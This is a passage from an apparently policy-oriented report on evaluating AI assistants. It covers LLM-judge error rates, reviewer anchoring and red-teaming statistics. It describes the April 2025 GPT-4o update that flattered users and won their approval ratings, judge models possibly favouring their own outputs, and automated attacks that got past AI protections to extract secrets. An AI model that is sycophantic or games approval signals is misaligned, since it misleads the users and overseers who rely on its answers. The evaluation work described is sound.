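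### Anchoring, fatigue and missing expertise

Reviewers who see an AI's verdict first may drift towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), following Tversky and Kahneman, describes anchoring as the pull of an initial value on later estimates, even when that value carries no information. In the teaching-video experiment, the experts recorded their own ratings first, and 17 percent of the revised ratings on planted errors still moved towards the wrong score. The effect could well be stronger for people who see the AI's score before forming a view, because they have no earlier judgment to weigh against it.

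Hiding the AI's verdict altogether can make reviewers less accurate. When Dong and colleagues left the judge's scores unaltered, seeing them reduced the experts' average error from 0.87 to 0.73 points. This may overstate the benefit, because the researcher who set the correct scores had also read the AI's comments. An agency can get some of the benefits of both hiding and showing the AI's verdict by having reviewers commit to their own before the software reveals it. If the agency wants to use human labels to correct the judge's errors, it should use the verdicts from before the reveal, because later ones are no longer independent of the judge.

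The effects of fatigue and time pressure are harder to quantify. Patwardhan and colleagues and Dong and colleagues did not vary how long or how quickly people worked, so we can learn little from their results about a reviewer at the end of a long shift. At ten minutes each, a reviewer gets through 48 outputs in an eight-hour day. If 2 percent of a nearly finished assistant's answers are bad, the reviewer will see about one bad answer a day, and could easily stop looking closely after hours of approving good ones. An agency can measure this effect by mixing known bad answers into the queue and comparing catch rates early and late in the day. Shorter shifts would make the review take more days, and a release team may be short of time.

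Reviewers also need to know the subject. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a senior ophthalmologist and a trainee rated 640 AI answers to questions about eyes. Their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.57 for completeness to 0.66 for accuracy, and the senior doctor gave lower scores on every quality that both rated. With only one person at each level, seniority may not be the cause. But the senior doctor may have noticed faults that the trainee could not, and if so, averaging their scores would hide some of those faults.

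### Disagreement worth keeping

Some disagreement comes from differences in values or professional judgement. As Propel's personas illustrate, a legal aid attorney and an eligibility worker may read the same ambiguous benefits rule differently without either being careless. The experts in GDPval also weighed style, format and relevance, on which competent professionals can differ. Treating all these differences as noise would replace several defensible views with an average that perhaps nobody holds.

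In the audiology study, one rater, a native Chinese speaker who scored only Chinese consultations, saw a far larger gap between the AI and the human audiologists than the other raters did. Without that rater, the AI's lead in Chinese cases falls from 1.75 points to about 1.3. Li and colleagues could not tell whether the rater was unusually severe or was noticing things in the language that the others missed.

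Giving reviewers some of the same outputs again a few weeks later is one way to separate noise from differences in judgement. Reviewers who contradict their earlier verdicts are adding noise, which averaging reduces. If two reviewers disagree and each repeats their own verdict, they probably hold different standards, and averaging would hide that. Keeping the individual ratings also lets evaluators analyse contested cases separately. Pakull and colleagues did this and found that LLM judges choosing between two discharge summaries were much less accurate where the experts were closely divided.

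When reviewers disagree about a question with a documented answer, such as the maximum monthly benefit, someone has made an error that needs correcting. When they disagree about a question of judgement, the report to the official who decides should include the spread of scores. An answer that four reviewers all score 3 out of 5 has the same average as one that two reviewers score 1 and two score 5. The first answer is mediocre, but the second may be excellent under one reading of the agency's policy and harmful under another, and someone with authority over the policy has to choose between those readings.

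## How often are automated evaluators wrong, and in which direction?

Once reviewers agree on a reference standard, an agency can count an LLM judge's mistakes in each direction against it. In a study at the Mayo Clinic, a judge passed about one in ten bad answers and objected to about one in twenty good ones. Other judges have been much more lenient or much stricter, and a few were both, depending on the quality they graded.

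### The Mayo Clinic study

The clinic's chatbot answers patients' questions before and after surgery about topics such as fasting, medication and recovery. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026) examined 1,285 exchanges between the chatbot and 112 real patients from March to August 2026. Two physicians from a pool of three independently classified each exchange. When they disagreed, they discussed the case and brought in the third if necessary.

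The physicians first decided whether a question was one the chatbot was meant to answer. If it was, the chatbot had to give an accurate and safe answer, or direct the patient to emergency care if the symptoms required it. If it was not, as with questions about insurance, the chatbot had to decline or redirect the patient. The judge followed the same steps. It received the question, the reply, the type of surgery and the approved guidance that the chatbot had retrieved, and it could also use a separate clinical knowledge base. The researchers refined the judge's prompt on 132 questions that physicians had made up, then froze it before the real test. If they had kept adjusting it to the patients' exchanges, the judge would have looked more accurate than it was.

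The judge and the physicians chose the same one of four categories in 93.1 percent of exchanges, with a kappa of 0.852. Merging the categories into acceptable and unacceptable replies gives this table:

| | Physicians: acceptable | Physicians: unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge passes** | 878 | 35 |
| **Judge fails** | 50 | 322 |
| **Total** | 928 | 357 |

The false-pass rate was 9.8 percent (35 of 357; 95 percent confidence interval 6.7 to 12.9), and the false-alarm rate was 5.4 percent (50 of 928; 3.9 to 6.8). Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the average patient contributed more than 11 exchanges and exchanges with the same patient tend to be similar.

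This judge was neither clearly lenient nor clearly strict. It was more likely to be wrong about a bad reply than a good one, but good replies were so much more common that it wrongly failed more replies than it wrongly passed. Its overall pass rate was therefore slightly too low, at 71.1 percent compared with the physicians' 72.2 percent.

Collaco and colleagues read the 50 false alarms. In half of them, the judge flagged a relevant reply for not answering the patient's precise question, for instance about timing. In another ten, it flagged generic or overcautious advice to call the emergency services. Some of these flags seem reasonable, and a stricter physician might have agreed with them.

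The researchers did not review the 35 false passes in the same way, although those matter more to patients. In 23 cases, the judge passed an answer that the physicians considered wrong or inadequate. In seven, it passed a refusal to answer a question that the physicians wanted the chatbot to answer, and in five it passed an answer to a question that the chatbot should have declined. The published categories do not separate a vague reply about bruising from dangerous advice about medication.

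The judge and the chatbot also ran on the same model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. If the model learned wrong information about a drug, the chatbot could repeat it and the judge could pass it. The approved guidance should reduce this risk, but Collaco and colleagues acknowledge that shared errors remain possible. They did not test a judge built on another model, so nobody knows how many of the 35 false passes have this cause.

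### Correcting the pass rate

An agency that knows a judge's error rates can correct the pass rate it reports. The earlier formula for the measured pass rate, *p* × (1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*) × *f*, can be rewritten as *f* + *p* × (1 − *a* − *f*). Subtracting *f* and dividing gives the correction, where *a* is again the false-alarm rate and *f* the false-pass rate:

true pass rate = (measured pass rate − *f*) / (1 − *a* − *f*)

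For the Mayo data, this is

(0.7105 − 0.0980) / (1 − 0.0539 − 0.0980) ≈ 0.722

which is the physicians' figure. The match confirms the algebra and nothing more, because the error rates came from the same exchanges. The formula becomes useful when an agency applies it to new answers that no physician has read.

The correction works less well with a poor judge. Dividing by 0.85, as here, increases any random error in the measured pass rate by about 18 percent. With a false-pass rate of 40 percent and a false-alarm rate of 20 percent, the divisor would be 0.40 and the error would be two and a half times as large. If the two rates add up to 100 percent, the judge passes good and bad answers equally often, and no formula can recover the true pass rate.

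The corrected pass rate can also be impossible. With the Mayo error rates, a flawless system would get a measured pass rate of only 94.6 percent, and a measured rate of 96 percent would be corrected to 102 percent. If this happens over a large number of answers, it suggests that the error rates no longer apply.

Near release, when few answers are bad, a small uncertainty about the false-alarm rate can greatly change the estimate of how many are bad. Suppose that 2 percent of a system's answers are bad, so that the Mayo judge would report a pass rate of 92.9 percent. If the agency corrects that figure using a false-alarm rate of 3.9 percent, the lower end of the confidence interval, it will estimate that 3.7 percent of answers are bad. If it uses 6.8 percent, the upper end, it will estimate 0.3 percent. The range is this wide even though the Mayo study is large by the standards of this field.

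### When bad answers are rare

Physicians found fault with 28 percent of the Mayo chatbot's replies. A system ready for release should do much better, and most of the replies the judge flagged would then be acceptable, even if the judge's error rates stayed the same. The table shows how the Mayo judge would rate 1,000 answers from systems of different quality.

| Share of answers that are bad | Bad answers flagged | Good answers flagged | Share of flags that are correct | Bad answers passed |
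|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28% (the Mayo chatbot) | 251 | 39 | 87% | 27 |
| 10% | 90 | 48 | 65% | 10 |
| 2% | 18 | 53 | 25% | 2 |
| 1% | 9 | 53 | 14% | 1 |

If 20 of 1,000 answers (2 percent) are bad, the judge flags about 71 answers. Only 18 of those are bad, and it misses two other bad answers. An official who took the share of answers flagged as the failure rate would put it at 7 percent, more than three times the true figure.

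The flags are still useful. Reading the 71 flagged answers at ten minutes each takes about 12 hours, compared with 167 hours for all 1,000, and careful reviewers could find up to 18 of the 20 faults that way. A pass is also informative, since only about two of the 929 passed answers are bad. But reviewers who see three false alarms for every real fault may start to dismiss the flags without reading closely.

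### Why the error rates may not carry over

All of this assumes that the judge's error rates would stay the same on a different system or a later version of the same one. That is doubtful, partly because some faults are harder to spot than others. The Mayo judge missed 9 percent of the faults in replies to questions within the chatbot's remit (30 of 324) and 15 percent of the cases in which the chatbot should have declined to answer (5 of 33). If the developers corrected every reply within the remit but the chatbot still answered questions it should decline, the false-pass rate would rise from 10 to 15 percent without any change in the judge. The 15 percent is very uncertain because it is based on only 33 cases, but the problem is general. Developers usually fix the obvious faults first, so those that remain near release are likely to be the hardest for a judge to detect.

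The false-alarm rate can also change. The Mayo judge often flagged replies as not specific enough, so a new version of the system that gave shorter, more general replies would probably cause more false alarms, even if physicians were happy with it.

An automated judge's agreement with people can differ widely between two versions of the same model. *Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested a university chatbot that explains the rules for postponing exams. It compared two versions of the same small model, a compressed copy hosted by the university project and a full-precision copy from a commercial provider. Three people and a judge based on GPT-5.4 scored the answers to 43 questions on a scale from 0 to 2. On correctness, the judge matched the human consensus on 18 of the compressed copy's answers and 30 of the full-precision copy's. Kappa was 0.14 for the compressed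 copy and 0.46 for the full-precision copy, with the same judge and prompt.

People scored the compressed copy at 1.24 for correctness and the full copy at 1.43. The judge recorded a much smaller difference because it scored the compressed copy too high, at 1.44. An institution with a small budget that relied on the judge would have underestimated how much worse the cheaper compressed copy was. The two copies also ran on different retrieval code, so compression may not be the cause, and the test was small, with 43 questions. Whatever the cause, the judge's agreement with people on one copy would have been a poor guide to its accuracy on the other.

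### Lenient and strict judges

Several recent studies let us compare the direction of judges' errors. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) used a Gemini judge to grade AI answers to business school cases, and three annotators independently graded ten of them. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) had people recheck 450 of a DeepSeek judge's verdicts on data analysis. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compared a jury of two models with licensed clinicians on 75 conversations between health assistants and simulated patients. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) compared two OpenAI models with human annotators on customer-service conversations with voice assistants.

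| Study | What the judge graded | Judge compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Farinas and colleagues | Correctness of answers about exam rules (compressed copy) | Lenient: 1.44 against 1.24 out of 2 |
| Patel and colleagues | Business cases | Lenient: 6.4 points higher out of 100 |
| Xu and colleagues | Data analysis | Lenient: passed 22 answers that people failed, failed 9 that people passed |
| Collaco and colleagues | Replies to surgical patients | Slightly strict: pass rate 1.1 percentage points lower |
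| Vatanparvar and colleagues | Clinical safety | Strict: 0.95 points lower on a 1 to 5 scale |
| Vatanparvar and colleagues | Task completion | Slightly lenient: 0.22 points higher on the same scale |
| Singh and colleagues | Confirmation before irreversible actions (telecom) | Very strict: 0.20 and 0.19 against 0.99 |
| Singh and colleagues | Reaching the goal after a speech-recognition error (telecom) | Lenient: 0.27 and 0.32 against 0.05 |

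The hospital judges in the earlier sections also differed in direction, with Croxford and colleagues' judge tending to score a little higher than physicians and Bassett and colleagues' jury scoring about a point lower.

The DeepSeek judge in the table agreed with people on 93.1 percent of answers, with a kappa of 0.86, which is nearly the same as the Mayo result. But most of the DeepSeek judge's mistakes were false passes, while most of the Mayo judge's were false alarms. An agency that looked only at agreement and kappa would have no reason to prefer one judge to the other.

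Xu and colleagues deliberately sampled about as many answers that the judge had passed as answers it had failed. In that sample, the judge's false-pass rate was 9.4 percent (22 of 234) and its false-alarm rate was 4.2 percent (9 of 216). But the judge passed only about 41 percent of answers across the whole benchmark, and reweighting the sample to match gives rates of roughly 6.5 and 6.1 percent. The judge still passes slightly too many answers, though most of the difference between the two original rates came from the sampling.

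The business-school figure is weaker evidence of leniency. It is based on ten answers, and the annotators wrote their own rubrics, so differences in criteria may account for some of the 6.4 points.

Vatanparvar and colleagues regard their jury's strictness on safety as desirable, because the jury is more likely to flag a potential problem than to miss one. This is a fair reason to use the jury as a first screen, although a jury that is harsh on average can still miss particular faults. Their main measure of agreement is less convincing. The jury's scores were within one point of the clinicians' in 79 to 93 percent of conversations, depending on the quality they were rating. But a jury that scored every conversation one point too low would also be within one point every time, and it would fail every conversation that clinicians gave a 3, the benchmark's pass mark.

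### Safety scores

The widest gap in the table is for irreversible actions by voice assistants, such as cancelling a customer's plan. The score is the share of these actions that the assistant took only after the customer explicitly confirmed, so a higher score means a safer assistant. By this definition, the two automated judges were far harsher than the human annotators, although the paper calls the humans stricter on safety.

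Singh and colleagues suspect that the rubric was ambiguous. When an assistant hands a risky case to a human colleague, a judge can credit it for caution or penalise it for leaving the task unfinished. All three annotators gave the telecom assistants scores of 0.79 or higher, so a single generous annotator does not explain the gap. The gap was much smaller in retail conversations, where the human score was 0.69 and the judges' scores were 0.51 and 0.43. However, the human retail score is weakened by one annotator's figures, which were identical across three different test set-ups.

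In both this study and *PatientAgentBench*, the judges were harsher than people about safety and more generous about whether the assistant had done what the user wanted. Two studies are not enough to establish a rule. If the pattern holds, the generous scores may be the greater risk for a benefits service, because false alarms about safety take up reviewers' time, while an applicant who wrongly believes a form has been submitted could miss a deadline.

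### One judge, many levels of agreement

Singh and colleagues also report that agreement between experts and LLM judges ranges from a kappa of 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of empathic communication, citing *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026). Kim credits the range to *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), in which three experts and three language models rated 200 conversations where one speaker describes a personal problem and the other offers support. The range is for only one of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with the median of the experts' ratings.

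The experts' agreement with each other ranged from 0.11 to 0.84, as wide a range as the model's, so the model's range alone does not show a defect in LLM judges. The experts' median kappa was 0.58 and the model's was 0.60, though the model had a slight advantage because it was compared with the median of three experts, which is a steadier target than one expert. The model also tended to match the experts on the aspects where they matched each other, with a correlation of 0.67. Experts agreed more about visible behaviour, such as whether a reply gave practical advice (0.77), than about whether it communicated an understanding of the other person's feelings (0.29). Much of the range therefore comes from the questions, and a different model would not fix the vague ones.

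Automated judges can also be wrong when the question is clear. The voice-assistant annotators were fairly consistent about irreversible actions, but the judges gave completely different scores. An agency therefore needs error rates for each item in its rubric, because a good overall figure can hide one item on which the judge is useless.

### Position, length and self-preference

Some errors follow from features of an answer, or of the test, that have nothing to do with quality.

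Position bias affects judges that compare two answers, leading them to favour whichever comes first or whichever comes second. It can be measured by running every comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time. A consistent judge that picks the first answer in 60 of 100 pairs should pick it in only 40 after the swap. If it again picks the first answer 60 times, at least 20 of its verdicts depended on the order. The usual remedy is to count a win only when the judge picks the same answer both times and to treat the rest as ties, but running each comparison twice doubles the cost. Randomising the order is cheaper and stops the bias from favouring one system, but individual verdicts remain unreliable. A judge that grades one answer at a time, like Mayo's, avoids this form of the problem.

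Length bias is a preference for longer answers regardless of what they add. One test for it is to pad an answer with repetition and check whether its score rises. Another is to take answers that people scored equally and see whether the judge prefers the longer ones. Scoring against a checklist of specific points helps, because padding does not satisfy any of them. Checklists also create a weakness, which Patel and colleagues acknowledge in their benchmark. Their judge checks whether an answer meets each criterion but does not look for false or unsupported statements outside the checklist, so a long answer that covers every possibility can earn all the points despite containing several errors. Adding a criterion that penalises false statements would partly fix this.

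Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to favour its own answers or those of related models. It is hard to measure because a model that ranks itself first may really be the best. In *PatientAgentBench*, the two models on the jury, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, ranked first and second of the ten tested. The researchers had removed the models' names from the conversations, but a model might still favour its own style.

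One way to check for self-preference is to compare a model's scores with those of outside judges. GPT-5.4 had ranked itself first of seven models on the exam-rules test, so Farinas and colleagues had two models from other developers grade the same answers. Both also ranked GPT-5.4 first. GPT-5.4 scored its own answers 0.13 points lower than Gemini 3.5 Flash scored them, about the same gap as for most of the other models. This is mildly reassuring, but GPT-5.4's lead over the runner-up was smaller than the random variation between runs, and the researchers concluded that they could neither confirm nor rule out self-preference.

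With human labels, evaluators can test more directly by comparing the judge's false-pass rate on its own model's answers with its rate on other models' answers. The simplest precaution is to choose a judge from a different developer than the system being tested. The Mayo team could estimate the effect by using a second judge, based on another company's model, to grade the same 1,285 exchanges.

### When several judges agree

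Adding more judges is a popular remedy for all these biases, and it works when the judges make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each pass 10 percent of bad answers. If their errors are independent, a majority vote passes only 2.8 percent (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). If all three make the same errors, the vote still passes 10 percent. If 6 percent of bad answers get past every judge and the remaining errors are independent, the vote passes about 6.5 percent, and adding a hundred more judges of the same kind would not bring that below 6 percent.

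Judges can make the same mistakes because they are trained on overlapping text and usually receive the same prompt and reference material in an evaluation. An ambiguous rubric or outdated reference answer may therefore mislead all of them. In the voice-assistant study, the two judges' telecom scores for irreversible actions were about 0.01 apart, but both were about 0.8 below the human score. If the annotators are right, the judges' agreement made a wrong score look reliable.

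Agreement on a ranking is weak evidence too. Patel and colleagues regraded the business cases with judges from three companies, and all three judges ranked the three leading systems in the same order. This suggests the ranking does not depend on the choice of judge, although three judges ranking the systems at random would agree once in 36 tries. The judges produced the same ranking on only 35 percent of individual questions.

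Agreement with human verdicts is better evidence, but Kim points out that even high agreement does not show that an automated judge is rating the same thing as people. If the better answers in a test are also longer, a judge that rewards length will agree with the experts until someone submits a long, bad answer. Planted errors can expose weaknesses like this, which judges and people share, if some of the faulty answers are long and fluent.

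## What does each method miss?

Error rates cover only the qualities that an evaluation measures, so a release can fail on a quality that nobody measured. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that had done well in automated tests and pleased the users who tried it. The company began withdrawing it within four days because it flattered people and encouraged bad impulses.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

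OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's flagship model. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. The April update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

During training, OpenAI scores a model's responses and adjusts the model to produce more of the kind that score well. One of the changes in the update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main scoring signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user.

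Before launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. It also ran safety tests, which mostly concerned malicious users but included questions about suicide and health. Experienced staff talked with the model in what the company calls "vibe checks". Finally, a small number of users tried the model in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product.

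OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. The company weighed the good results against the testers' vague concerns and decided to launch.

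The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night to limit the harm, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### Why the review let it through

The most obvious failure was that OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, which its Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. Grading the existing tests more accurately would not have helped. An agency can look for gaps like this by listing every rule its assistant should follow and, next to each, the test that would detect a breach.

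OpenAI also treated users' approval as evidence of quality. Its A/B tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. A model that agrees with people can do well on all of these. Thumbs ratings had helped to train the update, so they were a poor independent check on it. A benefits assistant could have the same problem. An applicant who reads that they qualify will probably click thumbs-up, and may find out only weeks later that the answer was wrong.

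The third failure was that OpenAI had no rule for what to do when the metrics conflicted with the testers' judgment. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) argues that researchers and engineers trust measurable scores over a gut feeling because they are trained to improve those scores. Lambert also says that odd-seeming models are common and hard to diagnose.

If so, blocking every release that feels odd would stop many good ones. Suppose that one update in ten is bad, and that testers feel uneasy about 80 percent of the bad updates and 30 percent of the good ones. Out of 100 updates, they would object to eight bad ones and 27 good ones, so fewer than a quarter of their objections would be right. OpenAI has not given the real figures, so it is unclear how much weight its testers' unease deserved. With odds like those in the example, it would be sensible to delay the launch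 for a few days while someone collects examples from the testers and turns them into a specific test. A few dozen prompts in which a user proposes something foolish might have been enough to identify the fault in GPT-4o.

OpenAI has since said it would add sycophancy tests and treat behavioural problems, such as deception, unreliability and personality issues, as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches on the basis of indirect measures or testers' impressions, even when A/B test results look good. It would also give some releases first to volunteers who want to provide feedback. These commitments give human judgement more weight but don't specify how serious an objection must be to stop a launch. And because the testers had not identified sycophancy, listening to them would have delayed the update, but OpenAI would not have known from their feedback what to fix.

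### When automated tests stop being informative

Developers can also end up relying on staff judgement because their automated tests have become too easy. Once every new model scores near the maximum, a test can no longer show whether the latest one has crossed a dangerous threshold. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, Anthropic assessed whether the model could automate research and development, including AI research, with possibly catastrophic results. Most of the relevant tests had reached their ceiling, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

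METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, examined this evidence in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The key survey question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. An employee who put the chance at 45 percent and one who put it at 0.1 percent would both have chosen it, so even 16 identical replies could not show that the risk was very low.

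Five of the 16 had at first chosen a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more doubtful about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question. Following up on only the worrying answers can correct mistakes in just one direction, because nobody asks the people who chose "unlikely" whether they misread the question. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges. It also thought the survey's title and wording might have nudged staff towards reassuring answers.

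METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It based this on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. Some of the evidence that persuaded METR therefore did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model. METR's review was also not fully independent, because Anthropic had the right to veto its publication, although Anthropic removed nothing.

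In *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly thought that releasing the model was correct but that Anthropic's decision process "is breaking down" and could not be relied on to give the right answer for Opus 5.

Anthropic's later system cards, which report its tests of each model, still include staff judgement. The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview again includes results from an internal survey, and gives examples of the model falling short of the company's own researchers. For Claude Opus 5 in July, Anthropic listed the trend in the model's capabilities and internal measures among its evidence on AI research. In September, Anthropic judged Claude Fable 5.1 to be well below the capability of its human researchers and engineers, and cited consistent findings from METR. It was less certain about biological weapons and kept the safeguards it had used for Fable 5,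 which made the release less dependent on the experts being right.

A bigger survey would reduce random error but would not correct an optimism that most respondents share, so it would not remove all of METR's doubts. In March 2026, 130 Anthropic employees estimated how much Mythos Preview had increased their output. The median answer was fourfold, which the company considers somewhat too high, according to The Decoder. METR was already sceptical of such estimates because of its earlier trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity.

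METR recommends letting staff give any percentage, or at least adding an option below 1 percent. It also recommends neutral wording, more respondents, and a record of how long each person had used the model. An agency that asks its caseworkers whether an assistant is ready could adopt all of this at almost no cost.

### The same models, with and without the public

The automated tests and expert reviews described so far usually examine what a system writes, so they can miss what happens when an ordinary person uses it. Bean, Payne and colleagues measured this with 1,298 UK adults in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Participants each received one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache. They had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home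 to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had supplied the lists of relevant conditions.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group whose members could use whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine. They also gave the complete scenarios directly to the models, and ran a version in which another language model played the patient.

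| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Members of the public using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People in the control group chose the right action about as often as people using a model, but their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If 34.5 percent of the people using models had named one, about 48 percent of the control group would have.

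A relevant condition came up in 66 to 73 percent of the conversations, depending on the model, well below the 95 percent that the models achieved when given the full scenario. One reason is that users left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those 16 the user never added more symptoms.

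Even when the model mentioned a relevant condition, many participants left it out of their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were correct. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 39 percent were correct, only slightly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random. The models also gave inconsistent advice. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

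Standard tests did little to predict how well people would do when using the models. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 exam questions about the same conditions that appeared in the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent on the questions for a scenario, while the people using it scored below 20 percent on the scenario itself.

Simulated patients did not predict real people's results much better. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the right action in all ten conversations or in none. Real people varied much more. Where simulated patients scored ten points higher on choosing an action, real participants scored only two or three points higher. Simulated and real scores for naming conditions were unrelated.

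The study's participants were not ill, and real fear or pain might change how people use a chatbot. All three models are now old, and newer ones may ask better follow-up questions. Bean and colleagues were unsure whether better models would close the gap or widen it. In August 2026, *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) still cited their study as its evidence on how the public fares with these systems, so the size of the gap for current models remains uncertain.

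Newer evidence raises some doubts about how models perform on their own. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6 percent of clear emergencies and was too cautious in 64.8 percent of cases that people could have managed at home. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* reports that in borderline cases, adding that family or friends had played down the symptoms made the advice much more likely to change, usually towards less urgent care. A simplified test case would probably leave out such a remark.

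Simulation can work better for comparing two versions of a system. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) describes an AI interviewer trained on simulated patients. It outperformed the original model in automated tests on 127 scenarios and in a randomised, double-blind trial, although the two sets of results disagreed in places. But psychiatrists played the patients in the trial, and they know which symptoms matter, so the result doesn't show that simulated patients can stand in for members of the public.

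A good total score can also hide a serious failure in the conversation. In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026), a language model and 12 clinicians interviewed simulated patients. The model uncovered 88 percent of the facts it was supposed to find, more than the clinicians did. But when the patient mentioned passive suicidal thoughts, the model changed the subject in most of the interviews.

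An agency can test for part of this problem automatically by removing a key fact, such as the applicant's savings, from each test question and checking whether the assistant asks for it. The agency needs real users to find out whether people understand and act on the replies, for example in pilots like those of the British government's GOV.UK Chat. Participants should say what they would do next, because a satisfaction rating would miss an applicant who liked the answer but misunderstood it.

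### Automated and human red teaming

Automation has a clearer advantage in red teaming. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people to defeat AI systems' protections in 30 security challenges. People who used automation on a challenge eventually succeeded 69.5 percent of the time, compared with 47.6 percent for those who worked entirely by hand.

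The main reason seems to be persistence. Automated sessions averaged 473 attempts, compared with eight for manual ones, and only about 2 percent of all attempts succeeded. The gap probably overstates how much automation would help a given tester, because people who can write the programs may also be more skilled testers. It also depends on how sessions were classified. Mulla and colleagues began by labelling sessions of ten or fewer attempts as manual, so people who quickly gave up counted as manual failures.

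Successful manual attacks took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for automated ones, partly because people rarely write a program for a problem they can solve by hand in a minute. For an agency, the number of faults found in a week probably matters more than the time taken to find an easy one, and automation should usually find more faults in a week.

Every challenge in this comparison had a fixed goal, such as extracting a secret, and software could verify whether the attacker had reached it. The results therefore show how well each method finds a kind of fault that someone has already defined. In *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025) argue that some risks depend too much on local norms and politics for a standard set of attacks to find them. They point to automated content moderation, which removed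 pictures of breastfeeding that broke no rules, while Facebook failed to detect hate speech during the crisis in Myanmar. They don't measure how many faults each approach finds, but they propose that experts write the attacks and software generate variations.

### Languages and settings outside the test plan

Gaikwad (2026) argues in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* that a benchmark contains only the harms its developers thought of, so testing against it more thoroughly cannot reveal the harms they missed. The paper is responding to some people's conclusion that human testers are becoming unnecessary, which they draw from recent comparisons where automated red teaming found more faults at lower cost. Human testers can have the same blind spot as a benchmark's developers if they share the developers' language and background.

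Medicine had a similar problem with pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin. Manufacturers calibrated them mostly on people with light skin, and the devices were in use for decades before a widely read 2020 study found that they missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. The calibration was sound for the people it included, and repeating it more carefully on the same people would not have exposed the problem.

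To see whether AI safety tests have a similar gap, Gaikwad gave 75 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Another model labelled 35 of the 375 responses in the other languages unsafe (9.3 percent) and none of the 75 in English, so a test in English alone would have found no unsafe responses.

The experiment is small, so the true English rate could be as high as about 5 percent. Translation errors may have changed some requests, and no native speaker checked the labels. If the grading model was worse at reading Yoruba than English, some of the 35 may be false alarms, and it may have missed other unsafe responses. The tested model is much weaker than current ones, so the result shows that the gap can exist but not how large it is today.

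The experiment also shows how much automation can do once somebody has noticed a gap. It ran on a laptop in about two hours, and anyone could repeat it in another language. But it only translated harms from an existing English list, so it could not find a harm that exists only in Nigeria, for example. Gaikwad believes automated methods are unlikely to find such harms unaided. This is the least certain part of the argument, because a modern language model might make some useful suggestions if asked. Gaikwad accepts that the claim would be wrong if an automated attacker working from an English-centred list found local harms as often as local people do.

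Another option is to fix problems after release, as users report them. Gaikwad agrees that this helps, but notes that incident databases draw mostly on English-language news. A benefits agency would face a similar bias if its complaint form were available only in English.

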